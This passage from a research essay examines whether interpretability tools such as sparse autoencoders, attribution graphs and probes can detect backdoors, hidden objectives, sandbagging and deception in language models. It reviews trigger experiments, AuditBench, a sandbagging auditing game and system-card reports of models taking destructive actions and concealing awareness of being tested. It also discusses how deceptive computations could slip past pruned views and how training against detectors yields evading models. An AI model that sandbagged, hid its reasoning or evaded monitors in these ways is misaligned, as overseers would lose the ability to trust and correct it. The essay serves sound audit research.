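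Kumar's test also assumed a lot of prior knowledge. It required the original model and labels showing which prompts had the trigger, and Kumar used those labels to choose the best of thousands of features. A feature that responded only to the text "2024" and had no role in the insecure code could have scored just as well.

### Dictionaries with and without the trigger

Antoun and colleagues varied how often the trigger appeared in the dictionary's training data. They studied Gaperon, a family of English–French models whose developers had trained them to switch to French or German after a particular three-word phrase in mock Latin. The team trained SAEs for the 1B and 8B parameter versions, then looked for features active at the end of the phrase but not on translation requests or ordinary text. The table gives the best F1 scores for the 8B model with their default SAE design.

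| Share of examples with a trigger in the SAE's training data | French, layer 15 | German, layer 15 | French, layer 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.17 |
| 0.02% | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| 1% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.87 |

Scores rose with exposure, as expected if training favours common concepts. But even the trigger in the middle row is very common, appearing in one of every 5,000 examples. These scores are also the best from many runs. At layer 15, the median run with 0.02% exposure scored only 0.32 for French and 0.70 for German.

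The top row is surprisingly good for dictionaries trained without either phrase. This may be partly because the triggers use the model's existing machinery for switching languages, as earlier work on the same models found. The training data contained plenty of French and some German, so a dictionary could learn features for those languages without learning about the trigger. In the same runs at layer 15, activating a single feature made the model continue ordinary English prompts in French 91% of the time, or in German 93% of the time.

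But those dictionaries seem to have missed how the phrase triggers the change of language. When the team replaced the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, the triggered model switched to French only 16% of the time and never to German. Much of the signal that caused the switch must therefore have been in the reconstruction error. The missing examples may not be the only cause, because some SAEs with 1% exposure also failed to preserve the switch. All these SAEs were extremely sparse, with a target of one or five active features per token.

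Antoun and colleagues describe the condition without triggers as an approximation to a blind audit, but only the dictionary's training excluded the trigger phrase. The researchers ranked the dictionary's features using 5,000 prompts that contained the phrase, and they knew from earlier work where in the model to look.

Even a nearly perfect score may not be good enough for monitoring a rare trigger. One French feature activated on all 5,000 triggered prompts and had a precision of 99.8%, which implies about ten false alarms in roughly 100 million tokens of comparison text. If the trigger occurred once in ten billion tokens, that false alarm rate would produce about a thousand false alarms for every correct detection.

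Features that detect a trigger may play no part in causing the behaviour it triggers. With 1% exposure at layer 15, features in the attention and MLP outputs reached an F1 of 1.00, but ablating them lowered the rate of language switching by at most 4 percentage points. Ablating residual-stream features lowered it from 82% to 3% for French and from 92% to zero for German. An auditor who found one of the attention features would have good evidence that the model treated the phrase differently from other text, but could remove the feature without removing the backdoor.

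### Features that look normal without the trigger

In *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The triggers were a rare token, a natural phrase or a style of writing. Some backdoors were trained with falsely labeled examples ("dirty-label") and others with only correctly labeled ones ("clean-label").

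The team ran a clean model and a backdoored one on the same prompts, with and without the trigger, and measured how far the logits shifted towards the attacker's chosen answer. For one phrase trigger in Gemma, the total shift was 18.7. Adding the trigger to the clean model accounted for 0.5 of this, and running the backdoored model without the trigger accounted for almost none. The other 18.2 appeared only when the backdoored model received the trigger, so comparing the two models' answers on ordinary prompts would have shown almost no difference.

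They then took the SAE features that contributed most to such shifts and sorted them into types by when they were active. For each type, the table gives the activity of one example feature in Gemma and the type's share of the top features across all three models.

| Type | Clean model, no trigger | Clean model, trigger | Backdoored, no trigger | Backdoored, trigger | Share, dirty-label | Share, clean-label |
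|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 14.1 | 47.0% | 20.8% |
| Mixed | 27.6 | 26.1 | 28.7 | 52.9 | 19.3% | 45.9% |
| Suppressed | 15.6 | 14.9 | 13.0 | 0.0 | 25.5% | 20.9% |
| Weight-modified | 2.8 | 2.8 | 9.5 | 9.8 | 8.3% | 12.3% |

An auditor without the trigger would see nothing unusual in the interaction features. Mixed features, the most common type in clean-label backdoors, also activate on ordinary text, so their labels would probably describe that use. Even if the auditor had a triggering prompt, its attribution graph would leave out suppressed features, because they are inactive on that prompt. An auditor with a clean version of the model could, however, spot weight-modified features on ordinary prompts. These make up about one in eight of the top features in clean-label backdoors.

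This sorting required the trigger, the attacker's answer and a clean model. Zeng and colleagues also tested a method that needs neither the trigger nor the answer. It compares each feature's average activity on a batch of suspicious inputs with its average on inputs known to be clean:

score = |average on suspicious inputs − average on clean inputs| / (standard deviation on clean inputs + *ε*)

Here *ε* is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The team set the highest-scoring features to their values in a clean fine-tuned model. This reduced the backdoors' success rate on triggered inputs from 61–100% to at most 15.4%. When the team used the original pretrained model as the reference instead, the highest success rate was 28.2%. These figures measure how well the method disables a backdoor, not how often it would detect one. They are also somewhat optimistic, because the team reported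 the lowest success rate among settings that left normal accuracy nearly intact, and a real defender wouldn't know which setting achieved it.

The score also depends on what fraction of the suspicious inputs contain the trigger. For the interaction feature in the table, the average rises by 13.7 if all of them contain it, by 0.137 if 1% do, and by about 0.00001 if one in a million does. The method therefore suits an auditor who already has a small batch of suspicious inputs, but not one who is searching ordinary traffic for a rare trigger.

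### From planted triggers to natural ones

Behaviours that nobody planted may also depend on rare conditions, but planted ones are probably easier to detect. Their triggers are usually clear-cut, since a fixed phrase is either present or absent, whereas a natural trigger might be a matter of degree. Their effects are also strong, because researchers train the model until the trigger works nearly every time. Antoun and colleagues caution that backdoors with more diffuse aims may use different positions and parts of the model.

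Zeng and colleagues' results provide a little evidence on trigger sharpness because they cover both fixed phrases and writing styles, which are less distinct. On their safety dataset, with the clean fine-tuned model as the reference, backdoors with phrase triggers succeeded on at most 1.5% of inputs after the intervention, while those with style triggers still succeeded on 5.6% to 15.4%. But both kinds were trained in deliberately, so the comparison provides little evidence of how a natural trigger would look inside a model.

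In another respect, planted triggers may be harder cases than natural ones. Someone can teach a model a trigger using a concentrated set of examples that never appears in the text used to train the dictionary. A natural computation has to develop from the model's own training, where a very rare condition gives the model few chances to learn anything specific. Models don't always learn even deliberate triggers. In early tests, Antoun and colleagues found no reliable response to the trigger in Apertus, another family of models, whose pretraining data included 50 trigger conversations, each repeated twice. They suggest there were too few examples.

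A natural rare-trigger computation is therefore more likely to be an unusual combination of common parts. Suppose a behaviour needs three conditions, each of which holds independently on one token in 1,000. In 16 billion tokens, each condition holds about 16 million times, so a large dictionary would probably have a feature for each. All three hold together only about 16 times. An auditor who examined a million tokens would have about a 0.1% chance of seeing the combination.

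In that case, the dictionary would contain the right features, and the loss would come almost entirely from the choice of prompts. The auditor could activate the features together instead of waiting for a natural example. But 10,000 features can form about 170 billion groups of three, so the auditor would need some idea of which groups to try.

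## Could pruning hide deception from an auditor?

Auditors who suspect a model of deception have an extra reason to look inside it, because its answers are poor evidence. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, compares testing a model's behaviour for deceit to finding terrorists by asking people whether they are terrorists. The answers may help, but nobody should rely on them. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Amodei hopes for an "MRI for AI", a scan that would very probably find tendencies to lie, deceive or seek power.

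A scan built from current tools would discard most of the model's activity, and a deceptive computation could be part of what it discards. For a deceptive model to pass an audit in this way, five things have to be true:

1. The computation is diffuse, redundant or rare, so none of its parts stands out.
2. The filters drop this computation, and not only noise.
3. The auditor can't see that anything important is missing.
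4. The verdict rests on the pruned view, with no other evidence to correct it.
5. Something makes the computation take this form, whether by accident or through pressure in training.

The five conditions aren't independent. Training that rewards a model for not setting off a tool could make a computation faint, keep it below the tool's thresholds and leave no obvious gap, all at once. All five could therefore hold more often than the roughly 3% of the time expected if they were independent and each had an even chance of being true.

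### Probes and the case for compact deception

Deceiving people consistently takes coordination, which is the best reason to doubt that deception is diffuse. A model that misleads users on many subjects has to distinguish the true answer from the false one and choose the false one each time. The simplest way to do this is probably with an internal signal that many later computations can use, and such a signal is compact.

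Linear probes provide some support for this. A linear probe is a weighted sum of the activations at one layer, with weights trained to separate two labelled sets of examples. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) describe a probe that Goldowsky-Dill and others trained in 2025 on simple factual statements, each paired with an instruction to be honest or deceptive. The probe then detected concealed insider trading and deliberate underperformance with an AUROC above 0.96. AUROC is the chance that a random deceptive example scores higher than a random honest one, so guessing gets 0.5.

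A probe can add up many weak signals, so its success doesn't prove that the signal is compact. Suppose each of the hundred weak parts in the running example is 0.04 more active when the model is deceiving, and varies independently between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.1. One part alone would rank a deceptive prompt above an honest one 61% of the time. The sum of all hundred would be 4 higher on deceptive prompts, with a standard deviation of 1, and would rank the two correctly 99.8% of the time. An auditor therefore can't tell from a good probe whether pruning would drop the computation, but can use the probe to detect what pruning has dropped.

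Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, tested compactness more directly. They recorded activations at one layer of Llama 3.1 8B on role-playing scenarios and kept the top 100 principal components, the directions along which the activations varied most. They searched for the subset that let a probe trained on role-playing best detect other kinds of deception, and selected 8 to 15 components, depending on the dataset. The probe's AUROC rose from 0.71 with the full activations to 0.93 with the selected components on reports about insider trading, and from 0.61 to 0.83 on deliberate underperformance.

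So at least in this layer, a few directions carry a signal that several kinds of deception share. But the search relied on labelled examples from the test datasets, which an auditor wouldn't have. In a version without those labels, a language model read the texts that scored highest and lowest on each component and chose 19 components that seemed likely to generalise. Those 19 achieved 78% of the improvement on the insider-trading reports but only 25% on underperformance. Yoo and Skapars didn't ablate any components, so it is unclear whether the model under study uses them to deceive.

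Natarajan and colleagues' results suggest that deception has several compact signals rather than one. They tested Gemma 2 9B on ten deception datasets. Probes trained and tested on the same dataset reached an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. The standard probe, trained on simple facts, averaged 0.689, and the best single replacement averaged 0.721. Picking the best probe for each dataset from a set aimed at different kinds of deception raised the average to 0.797, but the team made these picks after seeing the results. The scores of the 16 deception probes fell into four groups, one of which contained a single probe.

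Some of the near-perfect scores may come from quirks of a dataset, since a probe can learn any difference between the two sets of examples. The standard probe often flagged harmless fiction. It also scored 0.374, worse than guessing, on a dataset in which the model is pressured to lie about facts.

A probe can score below chance even when the information is present. An AUROC of 0, for example, means that the probe separates the two classes perfectly but with the labels reversed. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), probes for truth scored near zero at the final layer when trained only on contexts in which the model complied. Probes trained on both compliant and deceptive contexts scored 1.000 at the same layer. A failed probe is therefore only weak evidence that the information is absent, and the same is true of an empty graph.

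In most of these tests, researchers instructed the model to deceive or put it in a scenario that encouraged deception. A model that deceived without such prompting might represent deception differently. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, guesses that important abilities such as deception belong to the clean, interpretable part of a model, but says he can't be sure. His guess doesn't address rarely active signals, because a compact signal that is active only under an untested condition is as hard to find as a diffuse one.

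### Whether the filters would drop it

Suppose the chosen token in the running example begins a lie, and the true answer has a logit of 8. With all its parts, the lie has a logit of 10, so the model chooses it. With only the three strong parts, the lie would have a logit of 6, and the model would choose the true answer. The lie therefore depends on the hundred weak parts, but an L1 penalty removes them and a top-ten list omits most of them.

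But for the model to lie consistently, the weak parts have to act together each time. A dictionary can then represent their joint direction as a single feature, which would rank first in the graph. This makes it hard for deception to be both consistent and diffuse in the way that pruning most easily loses.

The dictionary might still lack the feature. The joint direction has a strength of only 0.4, and if the model rarely lies, adding a feature for it would do little to reduce the training loss. Yoo and Skapars also provide evidence that a size-based cut can remove a compact signal. When they kept the same number of components as their search had selected but chose them by variance, the probe matched the search on the easiest dataset but did much worse on the other two. An influence score should do better than a variance ranking if the signal affects the output, but only for features that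 the dictionary has.

A model could also mislead people without any shared signal. Nanda says models have a "long tail" of odd heuristics, special cases and half-learned habits alongside their clean structure. A hundred unrelated habits could each mislead people about a different subject. Pruning would probably lose many of them, but they wouldn't amount to a coordinated plan. An auditor might find them more easily by testing those subjects one at a time.

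### What a report of the losses can reveal

The loss from pruning is invisible only if nobody reports it. A pruned graph can come with a statement of how much it leaves out, such as Ameisen and colleagues' completeness score or Mazur and colleagues' accounting of each stage. In the example of the lie, the top ten parts add up to 6.28 and the true answer has 8, so anyone who checks the total will see that the list can't explain why the model lied.

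An auditor can't tell what a gap contains from its size, though, and almost every graph has one. Suppose graphs for ordinary prompts leave an average of 30% unexplained, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If a hidden computation raises one graph from 30% to 34%, it still looks normal, because about a fifth of ordinary graphs exceed 34%. Averaging over 100 prompts that all involve the computation would reduce the random variation to about 0.5 points, so the 4-point increase would stand out. But the auditor would first need to know which prompts to group together.

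Reported shares can also make a graph look more complete than it is. A commenter on Nanda's post warned that SAE reconstructions could "smuggle in" content through the exact strengths of features, or through features whose labels are slightly wrong. For example, a feature labelled "politeness" might have an activity of 3.0 on some prompts and 3.1 on others, and later layers might use that difference for something unrelated to politeness. The graph would still count the feature's whole effect as explained.

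Another commenter proposed making the gap harmless: if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out whatever was hiding in the rest. In principle this would work even if nobody identified the deceptive computation. But the understood part would have to perform well enough to use. A third commenter knew of no explanation that covered more than about 20 to 50% of even the small part of a model it addressed, so the proposal was far from practical at the time.

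### Audits of planted behaviours

Auditors usually have evidence besides a pruned view. Suppose a graph, a probe and a set of behavioural tests each miss 30% of deceptive models. The share that gets past all three is only 2.7% if their misses are independent, but 30% if they all miss the same models. Rare triggers move this figure towards 30%, because all three methods need an input that sets off the behaviour. Training data and comparisons between checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training) can sometimes provide evidence without such an input.

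In 2025, Marks and others at Anthropic and elsewhere had four teams, some with SAEs and some without, look for a hidden objective planted in a model. The objective was to exploit flaws in how training rewarded the model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three teams found it, and Amodei writes that some teams made productive use of interpretability tools. Such tools can therefore contribute to a successful audit, but four teams are too few to measure how much they add.

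AuditBench replaces the human teams with an AI investigator, so researchers can repeat the audits many times. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. They also used one of two methods to train each version not to confess, so direct questions seldom revealed the behaviour. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, audited each model 16 times with each set of tools. An audit succeeded if any of the investigator's ten final guesses matched the hidden behaviour.

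The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of audits with ordinary chat alone. The best tools, which used a second language model to generate many varied prompts, reached 51.6% to 58.0%. SAEs provided little benefit on any type of model. The five tools that used the model's internals raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the milder training against confession. They lowered success by almost 4 percentage points on models with the stronger training against confession.

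The SAE tool applies a series of filters to activations at one layer from 50 generic prompts. It first keeps the 50 most active features on each token. A language model then removes features that seem low-level or related to syntax, and discards tokens whose remaining features don't share a theme. In the running example, the top 50 parts add up to 7.88, just short of the 8 needed to explain the lie. The theme filter could also remove a token on which a suspicious feature appeared among unrelated ones.

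In the published cases, most misses seem to have causes other than pruning. One hidden behaviour was to give Anthropic researchers only positive feedback while treating everyone else normally. None of the tools that used the model's internals helped, probably because the generic prompts didn't involve anyone from Anthropic. A tool that made the model write the user's side of the conversation did much better, succeeding in 15 of 16 audits on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. The model wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic, which revealed the trigger to the investigator.

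Another model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. The SAE tool displayed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming, so the filters had not removed the evidence. But the investigator failed to interpret it, and kept asking general questions about puzzles and code without ever testing for the cheating.

SAEs clearly helped the investigator audit a model that was sceptical of AI regulation when discussing specific laws. The investigator found this scepticism in one of 16 audits with chat alone and in eight with the SAE tool, which displayed features for AI governance and criticism of government. With a tool that describes activations in ordinary language, the investigator found it in 14 of 16. That tool used activations from a different layer and presented them in a different form, so the comparison doesn't show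 whether the SAE's filters removed anything important.

The benchmark can't measure what the filters removed, because none of its 13 tool configurations gave the investigator the same SAE output without them. It may also understate the danger of pruning. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, interpretable part of a model, which may make the benchmark's behaviours easier to find than ones that emerge "more diffusely".

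More evidence didn't always help. Steering the models towards honesty lowered the success rate to 22.3%, because the steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have, which led the investigator to follow false leads. Adding a noisy tool may leave an auditor less time to use one that works.

### The sandbagging game

Sandbagging means hiding an ability during a test. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a red team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. A blue team of three or four people had to identify the sandbagging models. The blue team spent up to 160 person-hours examining the models without training them, then up to 80 more with permission to train them. The table gives the team's confidence that each model was sandbagging.

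| Model | Sandbagging? | Without training | With training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Yes, on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Yes, on hacking puzzles | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | No | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | No | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | No | 95% | 95% |

Under the game's rules, the team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. It probably exaggerated its confidence, because a win required at least 90% on each sandbagging model. Even allowing for this, in the first phase it judged the innocent models to be sandbagging and Cedar to be innocent, calling Cedar "the only model that should be deployed".

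The deception probes had correctly pointed to Cedar, which scored high on many of the tests at both a middle layer and the final one. No other model scored high as consistently. But harmless habits in other models also set off the probes, and the team couldn't tell whether the probes were detecting deception or something else. It relied mainly on transcripts and on how much different prompts improved each model's results. The team missed Cedar because it gave too little weight to the probe scores, not because of pruning or a missing trigger.

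Oak is a different case. After the game, Taylor and colleagues found that their probes scored Oak no higher when it was sandbagging than when it had the password. Oak underperformed on hacking puzzles, often by using its software tools incorrectly, which doesn't require a false statement. The probes were trained on true and false statements under honest and dishonest instructions, so they may have been suited to the wrong kind of deception. The tests included the puzzles, so again there were enough triggering prompts.

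The blue team didn't use SAEs during the game. Taylor and colleagues tried them afterward, when they already knew which models were sandbagging, and mostly inspected the features that were strongest and most often active. On Cedar and Oak, these included features for programming errors, hedging and refusal. The researchers still disagreed about whether this would have helped. On the same tests, the original Llama model's top feature was about refusing an unethical request, which could easily have made a model that wasn't sandbagging look suspicious.

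One relevant feature never appeared in the list of top features. Its automatic label was "The assistant acknowledging potential for incorrect information", and its activity rose more from ordinary chat to the tests on Cedar than on the original model. This is the clearest case in these audits of an activity-based cut removing something relevant. But keeping the feature might not have changed the verdict, because its activity was only weakly related to the amount of sandbagging, and it stood out only in comparison with versions of the model that the blue team didn't have.

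Training was more informative than any of these methods. Fine-tuning Cedar on a single correct solution restored its full performance on the task, which convinced the team that it had been sandbagging. The team ran out of time to do the same for Oak on the hacking puzzles, but its score rose by 35 percentage points in a later test. Some models that had not been sandbagging also improved after this training, so the training was better at removing sandbagging than at proving it. Neither result depended on finding the computation responsible.

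### White-box findings in system cards

AI companies also publish interpretability findings about their own models in system cards, which are reports on a model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 reports that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. Interpretability analyses indicated that the model was aware these actions were transgressive as it took them. The model also often recognised that it was being tested or reasoned about how it would be graded, but it did not always mention this in its written reasoning.

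Findings like these strongly support looking inside models, because an auditor who read only the written reasoning would have missed some of this awareness. They also show that current tools can detect at least some safety-relevant computations in a leading model. We can't tell from these findings how many similar ones the tools missed.

In April 2026, Anthropic published the card for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. The card's methods involve several of the selection steps that could cause such misses. *White-Box Interpretability*, an online summary of those methods, describes an SAE trained on a single layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model, at one point in training. The researchers used gradients to identify the features that mattered causally. Feature labels included "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion".

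*Section 4b* of the summary describes how Anthropic monitored training. An automated system identified features for concepts such as deception and cheating for reward, then regularly sampled transcripts and flagged some of them. This is a sensible way to find suspicious transcripts among many, but it can detect only concepts that already have an identified feature.

Anthropic's audits combine these views with other methods. The white-box chapter of its *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) also covers probes, comparisons of the model's internals at different points in training, and tests in which researchers inhibited the model's representations of being evaluated. Inhibiting these representations lets researchers check whether a model behaves well only because it recognises a test. Like the training in the sandbagging game, this intervention is meant to make behavioural evidence more trustworthy.

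### Accident and training pressure

A computation can be spread across many neurons without any pressure to hide it. Llama's arithmetic, for example, depends on thousands of neurons with crude rules, though nothing in training rewarded concealing it. Deception could be spread out by the same kind of accident. But ordinary training has no particular tendency to make deceptive computations harder for a given tool to find than other computations.

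That changes if developers use the tool's output to decide what to reward or which models to keep. Suppose half of the models a developer trains are deceptive, and the tool detects nine out of ten of those and never flags an honest one. The developer discards each flagged model and trains another until one passes. Only about 9% of the models that pass are deceptive, so the tool has helped a great deal. But it can't detect any of the deceptive models that pass, so running it again provides no new information.

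Here the developer only selects among finished models. If the tool's output affects the reward during training, the pressure applies at every step. Taylor and colleagues cite earlier work showing that training can produce models that evade white-box detectors. They barred their red team from training models against such detectors, to represent developers who keep these tools out of training. The probes' success with Cedar is therefore evidence about a tool that had never been part of a training signal.

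Monitoring a model during training doesn't create this pressure by itself, but it can do so indirectly if developers respond to each flag by changing the rewards or the data until the flags stop. Some of those changes will remove the problem that caused the flag, while others will only stop the tool from detecting it. Keeping a separate tool that has no influence on training would help developers tell which has happened, provided it doesn't miss the same things as the first tool.

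### What a clean scan would justify

Amodei argues that interpretability is useful even if current tools find only a small share of a model's concepts. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, and he thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, which would put the share found at 3% or less. He argues that each advance makes it easier to diagnose problems, and that the debate about deception will remain theoretical without evidence from inside models. He expected a reliable scan within five to ten years, and Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to detect most model problems reliably by 2027.

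Nanda once held a similar view but now doubts that interpretability or any other current approach will provide highly reliable safeguards against systems far more intelligent than people. He notes that researchers have no independent record of what a model is computing, so they can't easily tell how close they are to understanding it. His strongest argument is that researchers may well find a deceptive computation if they look for one, but to rule it out they would have to know that nothing important remains in the part of the model they don't understand. Nobody knows whether understanding 99% of the model would be enough.

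Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is deceptive, and uses a tool that catches half of all deceptive models and never flags an honest one. A clean result lowers the chance only to about 5%. To lower it to 0.1%, the tool would have to catch more than 99% of deceptive models. But because the tool never flags an honest model, a flag would confirm deception.

Amodei and Nanda disagree less about what to do than their titles suggest. Amodei wants to use the scan alongside other ways of training and aligning models, much as doctors use an MRI to diagnose a disease and follow its treatment. Nanda wants interpretability to be one layer among several, and points out that even an inaccurate method is useful if it tends to miss different things from the others. They mainly disagree about whether a clean scan could ever justify much confidence by itself. AuditBench's results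 favour Nanda's view for now, although its SAE tool used a public dictionary and an investigator far from the strongest model available.

Nanda has since moved further towards simple methods. In a December 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, he said his team had given up on fully understanding models and turned to methods it could test on concrete tasks. He cited Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet, where steering activations had worked better than more complex techniques. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he called himself "a big convert to probes". However, in the comments on his earlier post, he had written that he would be shocked if probes gave more than 99% confidence on unfamiliar inputs to new models.

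Probes avoid some of the losses from pruning because they can add up activity too weak to show in any feature or graph. But someone has to choose the examples used to train a probe, and one trained on false statements may miss a model that deceives by deliberately failing a task. A graph can reveal a computation that nobody had thought to look for, if pruning doesn't remove it.
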